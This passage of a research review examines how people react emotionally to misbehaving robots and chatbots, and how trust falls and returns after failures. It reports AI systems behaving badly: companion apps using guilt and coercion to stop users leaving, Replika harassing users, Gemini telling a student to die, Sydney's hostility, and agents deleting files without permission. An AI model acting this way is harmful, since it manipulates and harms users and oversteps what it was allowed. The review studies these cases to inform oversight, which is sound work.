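A robot that cheats at a game both surprises its opponent and causes them to lose. In *No Fair!!* (2010), Short, Hart, Vu and Scassellati had a small humanoid robot, Nico, play rock-paper-scissors against people. Hart's lecture slides, *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, describe three conditions, including one in which Nico simply played 20 rounds and a "verbal cheat" condition in which it cheated on three rounds. When Nico cheated, people engaged with it more emotionally and were more likely to see it as an agent.

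People may have been reacting to the cheating itself or only to its oddness, in which case any odd behaviour might have had the same effect. Litoiu, Ullman and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence that Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans*, therefore compared cheating to win with other deviations. They concluded that people have something like a detector for cheating and that a robot can trigger it. If so, a machine that gains something at a person's expense will seem more deliberate than one that does something equally strange but gains nothing. This fits Morewedge's results better than it fits the idea that people see intentions simply because they need to predict behaviour.

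Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and Scassellati, in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, added rudeness to the comparison. Each of their 80 participants played 30 rounds against a robot that cheated, cursed, insulted the player or just stretched its hand. The stretch is a good control because it interrupts the game without breaking any rule. Separating insults from cheating also matters for chatbots, since Sydney was rude to its testers without winning anything from them.

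When more is at stake, people can treat a machine's error as a lie. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie miscounted the items students had found in a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. Most of the students argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating, though they would probably have thought a vending machine that kept their money was just broken. About 65% of the 40 students held Robovie at least somewhat morally accountable, but less so than a human.

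### Autonomy, sentience and threat

The experiments with robots mostly varied how a machine behaved, but Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, varied what people believed about an AI's capacities. They separated *autonomy*, the capacity to govern oneself, from *sentience*, the capacity to sense and feel. These roughly match agency and experience in mind perception. After three pilot studies with 374 people, they ran four vignette experiments with 2,702 US adults and registered their hypotheses in advance.

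All participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks up information. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. In the version without autonomy, it stayed off until somebody needed it. The sentient version felt intense pleasure at the breeze, and the version without sentience felt nothing. Participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. They rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general.

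The first experiment (254 people) varied only autonomy, and the second (256) varied only sentience. The third (741) and fourth (1,451) varied both, so some people read about a Corion that had feelings but could not act by itself. The fourth also dropped "autonomy" and "sentience" as labels, in case people already understood the words differently.

In the table, *d* is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations. Partial eta squared (ηp²) is the share of the variation in answers that a description accounts for, after setting aside the effects of the other description. The paired figures come from the third and fourth experiments, in that order. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant.

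| Rating | Autonomy alone (*d*) | Autonomy, both varied (ηp²) | Sentience alone (*d*) | Sentience, both varied (ηp²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 0.14, 0.11 | 2.14 | 0.61, 0.49 |
| AIs deserve respect and protection | 0.44 | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.24* | 0.04, 0.02 |
| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.01*, 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.02, 0.02 |
| AI may harm people | 0.28 | 0.01, 0.003 | 0.32 | <0.01*, <0.01* |
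| Support for bans on advanced AI | 0.12* | <0.01*, <0.01* | 0.30 | 0.01 (a fall), <0.01* |

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy raised perceived threat more than sentience did, and that sentience raised moral consideration more than autonomy. This holds for the experiments that varied both traits, but not for the first two. In those two, sentience raised perceived threat about as much as autonomy did, and autonomy had the larger effect on whether people thought AIs deserved respect and protection. Even in the fourth experiment, sentience and autonomy had nearly equal effects on that judgment.

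People who read about a Corion with feelings probably felt more threatened because they also assumed that it could govern itself. In the second experiment, describing Corion as sentient raised ratings of its autonomy by 1.64 standard deviations, although the description didn't mention autonomy. When the later experiments specified whether Corion could act by itself, sentience no longer made people feel more threatened. So a machine's feelings seem to worry people mainly because they suggest that the machine might act by itself.

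The effects on perceived threat were all small. In the largest experiment, autonomy accounted for 0.3% of the variation in how harmful people thought AI was. Pauketat and colleagues pooled 42 effects from the four experiments and found average effects of 0.90 standard deviations for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. But those averages include the very large effects on ratings of Corion itself, so 0.70 is more than double the effect of autonomy on fear.

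Autonomy and sentience had little consistent effect on support for bans, which was measured with questions about several advanced technologies, including "AI-enhanced humans". Autonomy made no significant difference in any of the three experiments that varied it. Sentience increased support in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and had no effect in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues wondered whether news about ChatGPT or the explicit labels had caused the reversal, but removing the labels did not bring back the increase.

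People who thought AI more harmful did support bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. A rough calculation shows how both findings can be true. If perceived threat raised support for bans in line with the first experiment's correlation of 0.51, a rise of 0.28 standard deviations in threat would raise support by about 0.14 standard deviations. The observed difference was 0.12, which is too small to establish with 254 people. The fourth experiment was far larger and still found almost no difference, so one short description probably has at most a tiny effect on policy views.

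An earlier study by Złotowski and colleagues (2017) found a stronger reaction to autonomous robots. As Pauketat and colleagues summarise it, describing a robot as autonomous made people see more of a threat to human safety, resources, identity and uniqueness. It also worsened their attitudes to robots as a whole and increased support for halting robotics research. Both studies found that autonomy makes machines seem more threatening, but only the earlier one found that this changed what people wanted done. One reason may be that a robot has a body and seems more dangerous than an assistant that does sums. The studies also asked about different policies. Someone alarmed by an autonomous robot has an obvious reason to want robotics research halted, but a ban on AI-enhanced humans would do nothing about Corion.

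### Machines that state their own motives

Corion is very different from the systems that frightened people in 2023 and 2026. Its worst offence was reading about the weather when it should have been calculating, and the story about its boss gives readers a reason to feel sorry for it. The researchers also told readers that Corion was autonomous, so readers did not have to infer it. Someone who reads a headline about a "rogue" agent, a disputed term, is in a similar position, but a person using a real system has to judge from what it does and writes. An autonomous agent that has just deleted a user's files could alarm that person far more than Corion alarmed anyone.

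The older machines didn't produce statements about themselves, so when a computer crashed, its owner had to make up any motive for it. But Sydney wrote that it was tired of being controlled, and MJ Rathbun published a list of grievances. *Social Cognition Unbound* names three main factors behind anthropomorphism: the need to predict, the desire for social contact and the knowledge that a thing calls to mind. Sentences that begin with "I" and describe wants and injuries readily call people to mind. A chatbot that writes them could therefore seem to have intentions even if it were perfectly predictable and nobody felt a need to explain it.

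For that reason, the low ratings that Waytz and colleagues recorded for alarm clocks probably understate how people react to chatbots. But users may also discount what a chatbot writes about itself once they know how that text is produced. The two best-documented witnesses reacted differently. Kevin Roose knew that Sydney worked by predicting text and lost sleep anyway, while Shambaugh said he wasn't afraid because he recognised his attacker as an AI agent.

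Pauketat and colleagues expect that a chatbot would seem more sentient if it used personal pronouns to express empathy, and more autonomous if it switched between the roles of assistant and friend on its own. Their experiments used descriptions of Corion rather than conversations with it, so these are still predictions. A direct test would give two groups an agent that deletes the same ten files without permission. One group's agent would report only that the cleanup was complete, while the other's would write that it was sick of being told what to keep. Because the damage would be the same, any difference in how hostile the agents seemed would come from the words.

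## Which emotions do people feel, and what does each do to their judgement?

Someone who thinks a machine is acting against her may feel afraid or angry. Both feelings are unpleasant, but an influential psychological theory predicts that fear raises a person's estimate of the danger and anger lowers it. If the theory is right, two people who watch the same agent delete files could disagree about what it will do next because one is afraid and the other is angry.

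### Why anger might make danger seem smaller

Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, tested the *appraisal-tendency framework*. An appraisal is a person's quick reading of a situation, such as how pleasant it is, how certain they are about it and how much control they have. Frightened people feel unsure what will happen and unable to control it, while angry people feel sure what is happening and able to act on it. According to the framework, people carry these readings into later judgements, even unrelated ones, until the problem that caused the emotion is resolved.

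Suppose an agent deletes a folder. Another deletion seems more likely to a frightened user than to an angry one, because the frightened user thinks she can't predict or stop what the agent does next, while the angry user thinks she knows exactly what it did and can sort it out.

In four studies, Lerner and Keltner found that fearful and angry people judged risk differently. In the first, people chose between saving a fixed number of patients from a disease and gambling on saving more. Fearful people tended to avoid the gamble, while angry people were more willing to take it. In the next two, people estimated how likely they were to experience various life events. Fearful people were pessimistic, while angry people were optimistic and gave estimates closer to those of happy people. The first three studies compared people who were generally fearful or angry. The fourth made participants feel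 fear or anger, and the same opposing pattern appeared. People's sense of control accounted for part of the effect.

A later study applied the theory to the threat of terrorism soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003), angry people generally thought further attacks less likely than frightened people did, but supported tougher policies. So people who see less danger don't necessarily respond more mildly. By analogy, an angry user might get rid of a chatbot she considers harmless because she wants to hit back at it.

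### How well the theory has held up

The evidence is stronger for fear. Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020), in *The influence of fear on risk taking*, pooled 136 results from 9,544 people and found that more fearful people tended to judge risks as higher and be less willing to take them. The average correlation was 0.22, so fear accounted for about 5% of the variation. The effect was larger when people could win something tangible, such as money, and among people with clinical anxiety. It also varied widely between studies, for reasons that Wake and colleagues could not identify.

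Their figures fit poorly with the claim that anger pushes people the opposite way from fear. If it did, frightened people should differ more from angry people than from people in a neutral mood, but the average effect was smaller when researchers compared frightened people with angry ones (0.13) than with neutral ones (0.25). Only 15 results used angry people for comparison, so the difference may be due to chance.

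The effect of anger and fear on risk-taking may also depend on the source of the risk. *Emotion, Decision, and Risk* (Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez, 2012) compared bets on a lottery with bets on another person's behaviour. Angry people took more risks than frightened people with lotteries, but frightened people took more when the outcome depended on another person. Nobody knows which kind of bet relying on an AI agent resembles. Users may treat its next move like a lottery if they think it is faulty software, or like a person's if they think it has a grudge.

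The most direct check on the original studies is *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, in which Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated the first three studies with 780 Americans online, after reviewers had approved the plan. Participants reported how fearful, angry, happy and hopeful they generally were, then answered questions about risk. The table gives results from a draft of the paper. The first two columns show how fear and anger each related to the answers, after adjusting for the other and for happiness. The last column shows the unadjusted correlation with anger. A positive number means more optimism or more willingness to gamble, and an asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant.

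| Answer | Fear, adjusted | Anger, adjusted | Anger, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism about all events | −0.21 | 0.22 | −0.15 |
| Optimism about good events | −0.19 | 0.68 | 0.06* |
| Optimism about bad events | −0.22 | −0.20 | −0.28 |
| Optimism about ambiguous events | −0.36 | 0.51 | −0.05* |
| Optimism about unambiguous events | −0.14 | 0.10* | −0.19 |
| Willingness to gamble | −0.08* | 0.42 | 0.10 |

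The theory's predictions held for optimism overall and for ambiguous events, which are neither clearly certain and controllable nor clearly uncertain and uncontrollable. But for bad events, angry people were about as pessimistic as fearful people. This result matters most to an overseer, who has to judge how likely a system is to do harm. Anger was linked to optimism mainly about good events, so an angry overseer might overestimate her chances of fixing the system without underestimating the chance of further damage.

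The last column raises another problem. Without adjustment, angrier people were slightly less optimistic overall, because people prone to anger also tended to be fearful (a correlation of 0.54). The adjusted figures describe someone who is angrier than other people but no more fearful. A person whose agent has just wiped her files may well be both angry and afraid, and the theory doesn't predict which feeling will affect her judgement more.

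Lu and colleagues included hope because it is pleasant but, like fear, involves uncertainty and little control. The theory therefore suggests that hopeful people should be pessimistic about ambiguous events, but they were more optimistic (a correlation of 0.43). Here, how pleasant the feeling was seems to have mattered more than how certain or in control people felt.

Chambers (2024), who handled the peer review, headed his recommendation "Mixed evidence". The replication compared people's usual temperaments and left out the fourth study, so it doesn't show what a sudden burst of anger does. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* points out that when experiments do provoke emotions, these are usually *incidental*, meaning unrelated to the decision. In *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking*, for example, participants looked at pictures of fearful or angry faces before they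 gambled. By contrast, people who fear an AI system are afraid of the thing they have to judge, and their fear may be good evidence about it.

### Fear

A chatbot can frighten people by making threats, but also by seeming to have a mind. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Finding love in algorithms*, used software to analyse more than 35,000 screenshots and posts from a Reddit forum about Replika, a companion chatbot. They sorted the conversations into seven types, including intimacy, play and breakdowns in communication, and measured how each related to six basic emotions. Fear was higher when users confided deeply in the chatbot and it seemed to have a mind. Conversations in which the chatbot broke social rules or stopped making sense were associated with fear or sadness.

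Replika's users were talking to a real system, which many had chosen for company, while the participants who read about Corion were judging a fictional assistant. But a forum for Replika's users is unlikely to include people who were frightened enough to delete the app for good. The analysis also shows only a correlation between fear and certain conversations, so the fear may have come first and led users to steer the chatbot towards questions about its mind.

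A chatbot can frighten people even if they have no long relationship with it. In November 2024, Google's Gemini was helping a graduate student in Michigan with homework about ageing when it called him a burden on society and told him to die. He told CBS News that the message scared him for more than a day. His sister, who was with him, said she had wanted to throw all of her devices out of the window. Google called the message nonsensical and said it broke the company's policies.

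If the findings on fear carry over, people who receive such a message will overestimate the chance of another, or at least estimate it higher than calm people would. What they will do about it is harder to predict. Fear makes people prefer the safer option, which for a student is to close Gemini, but an overseer may not have a safe option. If a hospital depends on a system that has started behaving strangely, stopping it and leaving it on are both risky, so a general dislike of risk doesn't help the overseer choose between them.

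### Anger

Rudeness and poor service both make people angry with chatbots. In a bachelor's thesis, *Does it matter who is rude?*, Ludlage (2026) had 104 people chat for about four minutes with a polite or impolite partner. The partner was always an AI model, but half the participants believed it was a person. Those with the impolite partner reported more irritation and anger, and whether they thought the partner was human made no significant difference.

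With about 26 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The impolite chatbot also challenged what people said, while the polite one kept to hobbies and routines, so the disagreement may have annoyed people as much as the tone did. Still, the result suggests that an insult can annoy someone who knows, as Scott Shambaugh did, that a machine wrote it.

Some users take their anger out on the chatbot. TU Dresden's *Stupid computer!* (2024) describes experiments in which Brendel and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chatbot with a name, gender, picture and friendly manner, and others a neutral one. The researchers expected the humanlike design to reduce aggression. It generally made users more satisfied, which reduced frustration, but it didn't prevent aggression when the chatbot gave unsatisfactory answers. About 10% of all users became aggressive, and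 those users were less likely to use offensive language with the humanlike chatbot.

An operator who counts swear words to find problems could therefore underestimate how badly a friendly chatbot is doing. The other 90% matter too, because users can be disappointed without insulting anyone.

Anger can also come from a system that ignores a refusal. For *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) searched 35,105 negative reviews of Replika in Google's app store and found 800 that described sexual harassment by the chatbot. Users complained that it made advances they hadn't asked for and persisted after they objected. They described discomfort, disappointment and a sense that it had violated their privacy, especially when they had wanted a friend or something like a therapist.

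These 800 reviews can't show how common harassment was, because the sample left out happy users and many unhappy users never write a review. They do show that some people warn others after such an experience, which is as close as most users can get to correcting the system.

### Chatbots that won't say goodbye

The best evidence on what angry users do comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first had an AI model play the user in 200 short conversations with each of six companion apps. Every conversation ended with a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes used guilt, pressure or some other emotional tactic to keep the user there. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this. The chatbots used these tactics after only four exchanges, whereas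 Sydney often acted needy only after a long conversation.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people. Each person talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot named Jessie, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, imagined using the app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table gives averages from both experiments.

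| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Extra words | Intent to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 | 48* |
| Says that it needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 | 70 |
| Protests that it never got an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 | 60 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 | 43* |
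| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 | 74 |

*\*Not reliably different from the neutral goodbye.*

Every tactic kept people talking longer than the neutral goodbye did. De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how angry, guilty and curious they had felt, and how amused they had been by the prospect of more conversation, which the researchers called enjoyment. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words in response to all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer. The researchers suggest that angry users send a few quick replies to correct the chatbot, then leave. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the extra engagement.

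This answer depends on people's memory of their feelings, because they filled in the questionnaire after the conversation. Someone who spent a minute arguing with Jessie might remember the first message as more infuriating than it was. The experiment provides clear evidence that the tactics prolonged conversations, but weaker evidence that anger was the reason.

Users' replies partly support the researchers' interpretation. The researchers coded 250 conversations in which the user had replied at least once after the tactic. About 75% of users repeated that they were leaving. Negative reactions were most common when Jessie pretended to grab the user's arm (33%), and one person asked, "Are you threatening me?" But 44% of the same group were polite, as people often are when saying goodbye to another person, and one offered to talk again after eight in the evening.

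Clinging and coercion made conversations longer but made people want to quit the app. An operator that judges Jessie by time spent chatting would see an improvement, even though many of the extra messages came from people trying to leave.

### Unease

A machine can also make people uneasy without threatening or insulting them. In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots are almost human and suddenly seem eerie. By his account, people should like them again once they can hardly tell them from humans. This dip in liking is called the *uncanny valley*.

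Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that machines can be unnerving because they seem able to feel. In one experiment, people who saw a robot's humanlike face found the robot more unnerving than people who saw the wiring at the back of its head. In another, which showed no face, people read about a computer and found it more unnerving when it was described as able to feel than when it was described as able to plan and act.

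People therefore seem to feel uneasy when a machine appears to have experiences, while the Corion studies suggest that their fear of harm depends more on its autonomy. The first pattern would explain how a chatbot with no body can seem creepy. Kevin Roose's chatbot had no almost-human face, but it wrote about wanting to be alive. Some people who talked to Jessie also found its begging and grabbing creepy, and a few later posted on Reddit comparing it to possessive former partners.

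Evidence for the valley itself is mixed. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) says a convincing test should use machines at several levels of human-likeness (at least three or five, depending on whose criteria are used), have people rate how human each one looks, measure eeriness directly, and find a dip near the human end. It lists Gray and Wegner's study among those that fall short. This makes the study weaker evidence for Mori's curve, but its experiments can still show that people find apparent feelings unnerving.

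It is also unclear what unease does to judgement. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of uncanny agents and trust. Many found that eeriness reduced trust, while others found no effect. Most of the studies used still pictures or imaginary situations, and most asked people how much they trusted the agent without checking whether they relied on it.

The review describes a 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people said they trusted an agent more when it was more humanlike, but whether they followed its advice depended on how good the advice was. Similarly, people who feel uneasy about a system may call it creepy but keep using it.

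### Amusement and curiosity

Amusement is the least studied of these reactions, though Sydney, MJ Rathbun and Summer Yue's agent all amused someone. In the coded conversations with Jessie, only 3.8% of users responded with humour or playfulness. After Jessie told one user that it existed only for them, the user replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The researchers counted messages like this as negative reactions, but this one could be a joke, a taunt or both.

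Research on risk suggests that amusement could make people underestimate danger. In the replication by Lu and colleagues, happier people were more optimistic about every kind of event, including bad ones. But the study measured general happiness, and someone can laugh at a chatbot because it startled her rather than because she is happy. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who find a misbehaving system funny watch it less closely. It would be reasonable to worry that they do, since screenshots of an absurd failure can circulate as entertainment for days before anyone asks what else the system can do.

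The evidence for curiosity is stronger, and curiosity kept people talking longest. When Jessie said it had one more thing to say, all the users whose replies the researchers coded showed curiosity, and only 4% reacted negatively. The researchers found the same effect in a further experiment with 1,160 people, whether they had talked to the chatbot for 5 or 15 minutes. These people felt no more enjoyment than those who received an ordinary goodbye.

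People rated this reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, but it did not make them want to quit. An angry user has reason to leave and complain, while a curious one just asks what the chatbot wanted to say. If a manipulative system can avoid annoying its users, their feelings will give its operator little warning of the manipulation.

### From a feeling to a decision

Most of this research measures what people felt or what they said they would do. The button in the Jessie experiment recorded a real choice, but a very easy one, because participants had finished the required conversation, knew they could leave and affected nobody else by leaving. Stopping an agent can be harder, because the overseer may interrupt other people's work, have to justify the decision and be wrong in public.

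Pity is a partial exception, because researchers have asked people to switch off robots that beg them not to. A comparable experiment for fear, anger, unease and amusement would give people real control over an agent, let it misbehave and record when they paused or stopped it. Until someone runs one, an angry review or a racing heart shows that a system has upset somebody, but is weak evidence of whether that person would have switched it off.

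## How much trust is lost after a failure, and does it return?

In some experiments, people stop relying on a machine after seeing it make ordinary mistakes, even when it performs better than they do. In others, they follow a robot that failed in front of them minutes earlier. The results differ partly because people can lose trust in a machine and still follow its instructions.

### Giving up on an algorithm that errs

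In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people bet on either a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. In the first of five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, using application details such as test scores and interview quality. The model used the same data.

One group saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results. A second group made 15 predictions of their own and saw how close they came, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the true result earned a dollar.

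The model was more accurate than people in every study. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's when the forecasts were about business students, and 90–97% more in two studies that asked them to rank US states by number of airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and 610 of them (83%) saw the model do better. As a group, the 741 were still among the least likely to choose it.

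Dietvorst and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*, and attribute it to people losing confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. The table compares the average confidence of participants who had seen neither set of forecasts with that of participants who had seen both, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

| Study | Model: seen neither | Model: seen both | Human: seen neither | Human: seen both |
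|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: business students | 3.04 | 2.63 | 2.70 | 2.66 |
| 3a: airline passengers | 3.40 | 3.29 | 2.85 | 3.03 |
| 3b: larger repeat of 3a | 3.75 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 2.90 |
| 4: business students, betting on another person | 3.30 | 2.87 | 3.11 | 2.97 |

Confidence in the model fell by less than half a point, and in 3a the fall was too small to be reliable in this comparison. People who had seen both were at least as confident in the model as in the human, but usually bet on the human anyway. Most people seem to want a machine to be clearly better than a person before they rely on it, so a few visible errors can be enough to make them stop. But participants gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have rated the model lower to justify their choice.

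The finding has limits. People weren't averse to the algorithm at first, and those with no experience of either forecaster had more confidence in the model. Participants also had to let the model make all their paid forecasts or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) relaxed that condition in three further studies and found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This result is more reassuring for forecasting than for AI agents, because a user who can edit an agent's draft emails may feel in control of it without being any better able to stop it deleting her files.

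Trust can also recover with use. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that people's trust in an AI generally rose over a series of predictions as they saw it was accurate. Trust dropped after they relied on the AI and it did worse than they would have done, and their next predictions were also worse. The paper describes these analyses as exploratory.

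In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people were wrong to drop the model over ordinary forecasting errors, because it was still the better forecaster on average. But when an agent deletes files without permission, the user learns that it can do something she hadn't expected, so taking away its access may be sensible.

### Early and late failures

Følstad, Law and van As (2024), in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, found that an early failure damaged trust less than a later one, even though users had not yet had a good experience with the chatbot. They asked 257 people in the UK to complete three tasks with a fictitious bank's chatbot. About half had serious tasks, such as reporting an unknown transaction, and the rest had routine ones, such as scheduling payments.

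The chatbot failed on the first, second or third task, or on none. When it failed, it misread the question, asked the user to rephrase it and then gave up. After each task, participants rated how much they could depend on the chatbot for that task, and at the end they rated the chatbot as a whole. The table shows trust on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest). The first figure in each cell is for serious tasks and the second is for routine ones.

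| Chatbot failed on | Trust for task 1 | Trust for task 2 | Trust for task 3 | Overall trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No task | 5.90 / 5.37 | 4.46 / 5.74 | 5.58 / 5.61 | 5.1 / 5.3 |
| Task 1 | 1.10 / 1.04 | 6.14 / 5.78 | 5.53 / 6.13 | 4.3 / 4.4 |
| Task 2 | 5.83 / 5.49 | 1.03 / 1.14 | 5.02 / 5.85 | 3.8 / 3.9 |
| Task 3 | 5.84 / 5.34 | 5.27 / 5.67 | 1.18 / 1.19 | 3.3 / 3.7 |

Participants' trust in the chatbot on the failed task fell almost to the bottom of the scale. When the chatbot completed the next task, trust for that task was about as high as if nothing had gone wrong. Overall trust recovered less fully. After two successes, people whose chatbot had failed first still trusted it less than people who had seen no failure. Participants' mood also dropped after a failure and returned to roughly its starting level after a success. Overall trust did not differ significantly between serious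 and routine tasks.

The effect of failure order is hard to interpret, because everyone rated overall trust straight after the third task. By then, participants whose chatbot failed first had seen two later successes, while those whose chatbot failed last had seen none. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a late failure from that of a recent one. If everyone had completed two more tasks successfully before the final questionnaire, the gap between the groups might have shrunk. Half the participants also finished in under 12 minutes, and the bank was fictitious, so none of them had real money at risk.

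Trust may return even when performance doesn't improve. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) describes a bathing robot that began to make deliberate errors partway through the experiment. Participants' ratings of its reliability, competence and understandability fell, then almost returned to their original level while the errors continued. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the errors may have seemed less severe than those of a feeding robot in the same study. People may also have got used to them. An overseer who feels comfortable with a system again should therefore check whether anyone has fixed it.

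The type of failure may matter more than its timing. Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *The impact of peoples personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, note that people might react differently to one big error than to an accumulation of small ones. Følstad and colleagues cite a review which found that a drop in a system's reliability lowers trust more than a similar improvement raises it. They also cite Lu and Sarter (2019), who found that people trusted an automated system more after it recovered from a minor drop in reliability, but not after a larger one.

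Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that an automated aid lost more trust when it failed at tasks its users could easily do. This is a problem for language models, which can solve a difficult problem and then get a simple one wrong. A user who sees the simple mistake may reject the answer to the difficult problem, even though what she finds easy is a poor guide to what the model can do.

### Following a robot that has failed

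Some of the clearest evidence that people are not generally averse to faulty machines comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), 26 participants each interacted with a guide robot in an ordinary navigation task, and the robot performed poorly for half of them. When fire alarms sounded and artificial smoke appeared minutes later, all 26 chose to follow the robot's directions.

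The researchers then tried other kinds of failure on more volunteers. Of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked emergency exit, according to totals from Robinette quoted in R&D World. The first 26 had all followed it, so 11 of the other 16 must have done so too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the only way the team found to stop people following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some people followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

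Robinette's team offered several explanations. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The volunteers were mostly students, who may trust technology more than other people do. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, where some of the team worked, suggests that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. Wagner, who worked on the fire experiment, argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that people in emergencies tend to be tense and confused, and to react to a robot without considering how well it performs.

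The difference between these explanations matters for oversight, because someone who follows a robot out of politeness to the experimenter may behave more sensibly in a real fire, while someone who has stopped evaluating the robot may not. The count of 37 out of 42 is consistent with either explanation.

The same researchers got different results in a computer simulation. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) used a virtual maze to simulate an evacuation, and let people choose whether to use a robot as their guide. According to the institute, people in such simulations, which lacked a realistic emergency, did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. Someone at a computer can consider the robot's record without danger or pressure to move. Wagner argues that evacuation researchers can't assume laboratory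 results will carry over to emergencies, and need to test real robots in realistic conditions.

People may comply with a faulty robot even without an emergency. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), people visited a house where a companion robot behaved either correctly or erratically. The robot then asked them to do unusual things, such as throw away someone else's unopened letters or pour orange juice on a plant. Participants considered the faulty robot less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults made little difference to whether they did as it asked. Their compliance depended more on the request itself, including whether they could undo its effects.

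A faulty robot can even be more likeable. Mirnig and colleagues (2017) had 45 people answer a small humanoid robot's questions and build things from Lego at its request. Those whose robot made mistakes liked it better than those whose robot worked perfectly, but did not rate it as significantly more or less intelligent. Liking a robot is different from trusting it, and this robot's mistakes were unlikely to hurt anyone. But an operator who only asks users whether they like a system could easily miss its repeated failures.

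In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) had a robot ask people to let it into a university dormitory. Of the eight people who were approached alone and identified it as a possible bomb threat, seven let it in anyway, as did six of the seven groups that had the same thought. The numbers are very small, and Booth and colleagues call the result only a trend, but these cases still show that recognising a danger isn't always enough to make people act on it.

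### Why people obey machines they distrust

Dietvorst's participants chose privately between two clearly labelled options and had a financial reason to choose well. In the dormitory, refusing the robot meant being rude to it in person. The emergency left people little time to look for another way out. Such social and time pressure can keep people relying on a machine they distrust, which fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

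To find out whether a failure has changed how people use a system, an operator has to look at their behavior, such as how often they override the system, how long they take to approve its actions and which tasks they stop giving it. Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why. For instance, users might report that they keep relying on a system they distrust because they have no practical alternative.

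Researchers also need to ask whom or what people trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an AI assistant catches a human adviser's scheduling errors, either at the adviser's request or automatically. Participants rate their trust in the adviser, the assistant and the two as a team. The researchers expected visible checking to shift some trust from the adviser to the assistant or the team, and errors to make people less willing to use the adviser again. A single question about trust couldn't detect such a shift. The same problem arises when one AI agent checks another's work, because users may trust the checker more and the agent that made the mistake less.

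### Apology, denial and explanation

Once a system has lost people's trust, it can apologise, deny that it was at fault or explain what went wrong. In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) review research, mainly from 2020 to 2023, on apologies by AI systems. They describe three functions of an apology: comforting the person harmed, showing that the offender accepts a standard of conduct, and providing information about what happened and what to expect. They also list 12 components of an apology, including taking responsibility, explaining, promising to reform, offering to repair the damage and following through.

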